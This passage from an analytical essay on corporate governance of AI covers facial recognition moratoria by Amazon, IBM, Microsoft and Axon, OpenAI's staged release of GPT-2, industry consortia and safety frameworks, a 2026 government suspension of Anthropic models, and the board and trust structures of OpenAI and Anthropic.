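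AWS's service terms of May 2026 keep that limit. The moratorium covers the use of face comparison by "police departments" in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. A separate clause sets conditions for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in a criminal investigation. A trained person must examine the evidence before taking action that could affect someone's civil liberties, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. This clause would have almost nothing to regulate if every such agency counted as a police department, so Amazon appears to allow some investigators, such as federal agents, to use face comparison in ways it forbids to city police.

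That distinction became important in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition. The Justice Department said the project was meant to find nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information in images and videos. The campaign group S.T.O.P. accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium. Amazon denied relaxing the policy and noted that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces. Neither the company nor the government would say whether the FBI could use face comparison. The disclosure therefore does not prove a breach, but the moratorium's terms are so loose that the FBI might compare faces without breaching them.

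Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition to police in the United Kingdom. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon's executives insist they have kept the moratorium worldwide.

The moratorium does not cover armies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported, from leaked documents, that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an AWS data center in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the documents do not establish that the software determined any arrest or detention, or what human review took place. The military declined to comment. Truzman (2026) objects in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s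 Facial Recognition Tool* that the newspaper never told readers what the tool can and cannot do.

AWS responded that it cannot see what its customers do on its systems. If so, the company also has little means of checking whether police departments obey the moratorium. The study that shareholders requested would have covered sales to repressive governments, which Amazon's promise about police did not address.

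IBM's promise was also limited to "general purpose" software, meaning products that any customer can buy, so it did not rule out a system built for one government. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract to develop a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, including face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which it interpreted as opposing mass surveillance and racial profiling.

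Microsoft appears to have kept its promise best. It said it would not resume sales until there was a national law, and Congress has still not passed one. It later removed some features from its face analysis service, as Amazon's shareholders noted in their 2023 resolution, recorded by PRI. In 2024 it also barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

### Axon's ethics board

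Axon had gone further than a pause, deciding on its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition to police. Most of that board resigned in 2022, so the company no longer had the same outsiders to defend the decision.

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compare the faces of people near an officer with a watch list, the Associated Press reported. This was a limited trial, not a general sale, and facial recognition had improved since the board gave its advice, but Axon had returned to the use that the board had opposed. The board affected a real product for several years, which few ethics boards can claim, but only while management wanted its advice.

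### Where police get facial recognition now

There is no reliable national count of police searches, so nobody can say whether total use fell after June 2020. Police could still buy the software despite the pledges. When Amazon extended its moratorium in 2021, most police departments were buying from lesser-known firms, according to The Independent.

Clearview AI, the best known of these firms, built its service from personal photographs people had posted online. A New York Times investigation exposed the practice in 2020. Technology companies then took legal action, and nonprofits lobbied the US government to intervene. Cihon, Schuett and Baum present this as an example of the media's influence. But Clearview sells to governments rather than consumers, so it has less reason than Amazon to fear a damaged reputation. The company was still receiving millions of dollars from the US government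 in 2026, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

Local police may soon not need their own supplier of facial recognition. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces. An internal government document obtained by the news site 404 Media and quoted by Techdirt describes a plan to give a related app to potentially more than a thousand local agencies. An officer would scan a person's face, and the app would search more than 250 million government records. It would then show either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a code for getting more information from the agency. By June 2026 some local police already had access to an ICE app, Anderson (2026) reported for NPR in *Some local police have access to an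 ICE facial recognition app*.

Techdirt, which is openly hostile to the program, argues that Mobile Fortify cannot reliably verify anyone's identity and that the government released it without the required privacy assessment. In 2020, campaigners persuaded well-known sellers to stop supplying local police forces, but the app shows a gap in that strategy, because a federal agency can buy technology from other companies and pass it on to those same forces.

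Amazon also serves the police in other ways. Biometric Update reports that AWS introduces smaller surveillance companies to police customers. Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, did not use facial recognition in 2021, but in 2025 it announced a feature that recognizes familiar visitors. Senator Edward Markey objected, recalling that Ring had partnered with over 400 police departments by 2019, according to Biometric Update. Because householders tag the faces themselves, the feature is not police facial recognition and the 2020 moratorium does not apply to it.

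### The police case

Police have good reasons to want the technology. After a gunman killed dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, eight FBI agents and analysts per shift worked around the clock for three weeks, watching video of his movements over the previous month. An FBI official said Rekognition could have processed the same footage in 24 hours. Charities also used Rekognition to help find missing children and victims of human trafficking, and Amazon exempted this use from its moratorium.

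The Las Vegas estimate was a claim about what the software could do and did not come from a test. It also involved a man investigators had already identified, so a false match would mostly have wasted their time. A false match is more dangerous when police are trying to identify an unknown suspect. The ACLU says that facial recognition has already led to the false arrest of several Black men. AWS's requirement for human review addresses this danger only if officers are willing to doubt the match.

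Better accuracy would address only part of the criticism. Some people object to police being able to identify anyone on the street, and a more accurate system makes that easier. The ACLU wants to end police use entirely, whichever company sells the software. The figures in *Gender Shades* support a demand for better testing more directly than they support a permanent ban.

### Laws and how far they spread

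Cihon, Schuett and Baum expected strict rules in one place to influence others in two ways. A company that works in many places may follow the strictest rules everywhere because a single standard is cheaper to run, or other governments may copy the rules. Scholars call the spread of strict rules from California and the European Union the "California effect" and the "Brussels effect".

The paper's main evidence of copying comes from cities. San Francisco and Boston banned police use of facial recognition, and Portland, Oregon, restricted private use as well. By May 2021, King County, which includes Amazon's home city of Seattle, was considering a ban. Some places later loosened their restrictions. New Orleans restricted the technology in 2020 but in 2022 allowed its police to use it again to investigate violent crimes. Cities also cannot stop federal agents from using facial recognition on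 their streets.

Congress has not made the city bans on police facial recognition national policy. Members introduced several bills before 2021 and have introduced more since, but Congress has not passed a general limit on police use. In September 2026 lawmakers revived a broader proposal that would require explicit approval from Congress for federal biometric systems, which identify people by physical features such as the face. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes the proposal as a moratorium, but it is still a bill.

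In April 2021 the European Commission proposed treating all remote biometric identification as high-risk, so that an outside body would have to check such systems, and prohibiting some police uses, with narrow exceptions. The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from identifying people by their faces in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding missing persons, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. They may still search recorded footage under certain conditions. The Act also prohibits companies from building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

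Companies have shown little sign of extending the European rules to the rest of the world. A supplier can sell live facial recognition to a police force in Canada while withholding it from one in France, because each force is a separate customer with its own contract. Companies have more reason to adopt one standard for a mass-market product that they would otherwise have to redesign for each country. The broadest limits on US police came from the companies' own pledges in 2020, which went beyond what most local laws required. Microsoft has repeatedly asked for federal regulation, and Amazon has said it supports it too. A national law would bind Clearview and the other suppliers that never made a pledge.

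## Releasing powerful models: managers, consortia and those who control the company

In 2019, managers and researchers at OpenAI chose to hold back the company's language model GPT-2, and an industry body then tried to make such caution common practice. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* presents this as its example of managers, workers and a consortium working together.

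### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The model could continue a given opening in coherent prose for a page or more, though it often took a few tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such a system to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It therefore published only a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

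In May 2019 OpenAI began to call its approach "staged release". It would publish larger versions of its model one at a time and study the effects of each before publishing the next. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said or did at this step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the three larger versions |
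| May | 355 million | Judged that many others could already train a similar model; offered the larger versions to research partners |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Found no strong evidence of misuse |

Four research institutions studied the models between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. But a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

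OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The researchers found some people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they could easily miss a government or another well-funded group.

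Nine months without visible misuse may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the danger was small from the start. Lawfare recounted that some critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others said it should rename itself "ClosedAI".

Cihon, Schuett and Baum value the case mainly because a written policy affected a real decision. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. The GPT-2 team cited that passage and set up a review before each release. The authors infer that managers took part, partly because the team included OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no account from inside the company. OpenAI also gave up little by holding GPT-2 back, because the model was a research result that the company was not selling.

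### The Partnership on AI and Salesforce

A company that withholds a model gains little if a competitor publishes a similar one. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, of which it was a member, held a dinner to discuss this problem. Guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company and had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough, such as software that finds security flaws automatically.

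Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the guests doubted one organization could keep a discovery from the world. They thought it could probably delay the discovery by months or years, so the important question was what defenses people could build in that time. Twenty researchers surveyed afterwards disagreed on whether to publish openly, review work first or share it only within trusted groups, but they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

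The Partnership then advised the software company Salesforce on its language model CTRL. CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. Salesforce reviewed the risks, consulted the Partnership and outside members of its ethics council, and then published several full-sized versions at once. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the decision to information security, where researchers need access to dangerous tools to build defenses.

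The consortium therefore spread the practice of reviewing a model before publication, but in this case it did not spread staged release. Cihon, Schuett and Baum cite CTRL as evidence that the Partnership could advance publishing practices across organizations, but they do not mention that Salesforce made the opposite decision from OpenAI. Salesforce's release also weakened the case for withholding GPT-2. By November, OpenAI had acknowledged that others had released larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

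Staged release spread to some other developers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their model Grover, and Hugging Face decided not to release one of its models. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, the Partnership on AI later made six recommendations for responsible publication. It then developed shared protocols for large models.

### How developers decide on releases now

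From GPT-3 in 2020 onward, OpenAI kept its strongest models on its own servers and let customers use them over the internet. Schuett and colleagues call this "structured access" and explain that it lets a company check who its customers are and restrict their access. A company can also withdraw a hosted model, but not one that people have downloaded. Staged release now usually means admitting more customers over time. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

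The reviews have also become more formal. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published safety frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum now does some of the work on these frameworks that the Partnership on AI did on publication. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Because its members are all companies, the Forum is closer than the Partnership to the people who make release decisions, but it has no nonprofit members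 to object to those decisions.

Lawmakers have since made parts of this voluntary practice compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. To show compliance, companies can sign a code of practice that commits them to give regulators a safety framework and, in some cases, to publish a summary.

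Cihon, Schuett and Baum correctly predicted that binding laws would draw on existing soft law, but these laws leave most of their content to the companies. A developer in California largely chooses its own thresholds for danger, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum's warning about lobbying applies to one of their own examples of a useful consortium. The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade body, had brought together over 50 companies to write a standard for AI in healthcare. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53, a bill that Anthropic endorsed. This shows that a body that writes good standards may still resist binding ones, though it does not prove bad faith, since a poorly written law can do harm.

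Insurers have done less than Cihon, Schuett and Baum hoped. Their survey paper suggested that insurers could require AI companies to manage risks properly, as they already did for cybersecurity, but warned that some AI risks would be hard to price. In 2025 some US insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to an audit, but mainly for businesses that sell or use AI agents. Its policies give it little influence over whether a leading developer releases a new model.

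### The government takes two models offline

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's decision to release two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. On June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive that barred any foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers.

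The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. This account comes from the company under restriction, and the government had broader reasons for concern. Anthropic itself had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit.

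On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI said it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to this at the administration's request but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

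Like the GPT-2 release, OpenAI's limited launch gave trusted users access first, but this time the government approved the users. The episode complicates the survey's view that governments respond late to new technology, because officials acted within days, using a power meant for exports. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and O'Brien reported that officials had not yet fully developed the review framework.

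Many people who work on AI wanted the government to plan ahead instead. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company can tell its staff that a competitor would take any work it turned down, but a government rule could bind every company at once. By appealing to the government, however, the signatories gave up some of their leverage, because it does not depend on their labor as their employers do.

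### Investors and founders' votes

A company's directors have formal authority over its managers, and shareholders usually elect the directors. Cihon, Schuett and Baum argue that this gives investors great power in principle but much less in practice, because replacing a board is expensive and rare. They cite a study finding that activist investors launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats.

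Some founders have also arranged to keep control after selling most of the company. Alphabet's founders own a minority of the shares but hold a majority of the votes, because most of their shares carry ten votes each. Facebook has a similar structure. The investment manager Hermes joined other investors in asking Alphabet to create a board committee to oversee risks to society. The proposal failed, partly because the founders did not support it, and it could not have passed without their votes. No founder held a majority of the votes at Amazon, but a shareholder proposal there for a study of facial recognition also failed.

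Cihon, Schuett and Baum expected investors to have more influence over smaller private companies, which have fewer sources of funding. OpenAI was an unusual test of this idea in 2023, because its investors had no vote over the board.

### OpenAI: the board and its successor

OpenAI was then a business controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors had a duty to its mission and not to investors. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Investors also pressed for his return. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

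The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Without its staff and Microsoft's support, the company they controlled would have been worth very little. This supports the survey's claim that workers with scarce skills can influence managers and boards. But the employees used that power to defend the chief executive against the board that was supposed to protect the mission, and many of them stood to profit from a planned sale of shares. The case does not fit Cihon, Schuett and Baum's discussion of workers, which treats them mostly as a check on management.

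Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review of the crisis found that OpenAI's board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. The crisis therefore does not show whether staff and investors would also have sided with Altman against directors who were trying to stop a dangerous release.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed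 the restructuring.

These terms give the committee a power that outsiders can cite if it fails to act. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Aprill thinks it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board but has no vote there.

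Altman still ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and the committee has to intervene if it disagrees. This is a weaker check than requiring the committee's approval for every release. Aprill also pointed out that the companies have to publish very little about how they govern themselves, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the committee uses its power well.

### Anthropic: the trust and the founders

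Anthropic's founders include Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's original announcement of GPT-2. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that divides control between its seven founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic kept this structure when it went public in November 2026.

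Ordinary shareholders at Anthropic, like those at Alphabet, therefore cannot pass a resolution that the founders oppose. But Anthropic also has the trust, which could replace a majority of the board against the founders' wishes, and Alphabet has no comparable body. The drawback of shielding managers from shareholders who want faster profits is that it also shields them from shareholders like Hermes, who want more attention given to risks to society.

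The trust's independence depends on who its members are. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", though he also considers it one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance. He told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

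Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. That exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on that committee. The company has a separate board committee for safety and risk.

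Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation offers some protection against a takeover. Directors of an ordinary company may have to accept a very high offer even from a buyer they distrust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Twitter's directors were in that position when Elon Musk bid for the company, and that the directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. But Anthropic has wide discretion over how to measure its benefit to society, according to experts cited in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, so the public cannot enforce that duty directly.

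Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that any of these structures makes much difference. She compares Google, a conventional corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three favor money over mission when the two conflict. Training and running AI systems is so expensive that companies must keep attracting investment. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

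Her explanation fits OpenAI in 2023, when investors and employees defeated a board that owed them nothing, but it does not hold in every case. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and lost military business, although the refusal may also have won it customers who were angry with OpenAI. That decision does not show that the trust works, because Anthropic's managers wanted to refuse and nobody had to overrule them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The test is harder for the trust, because its directors would have to impose that cost on managers who did not want to accept it.
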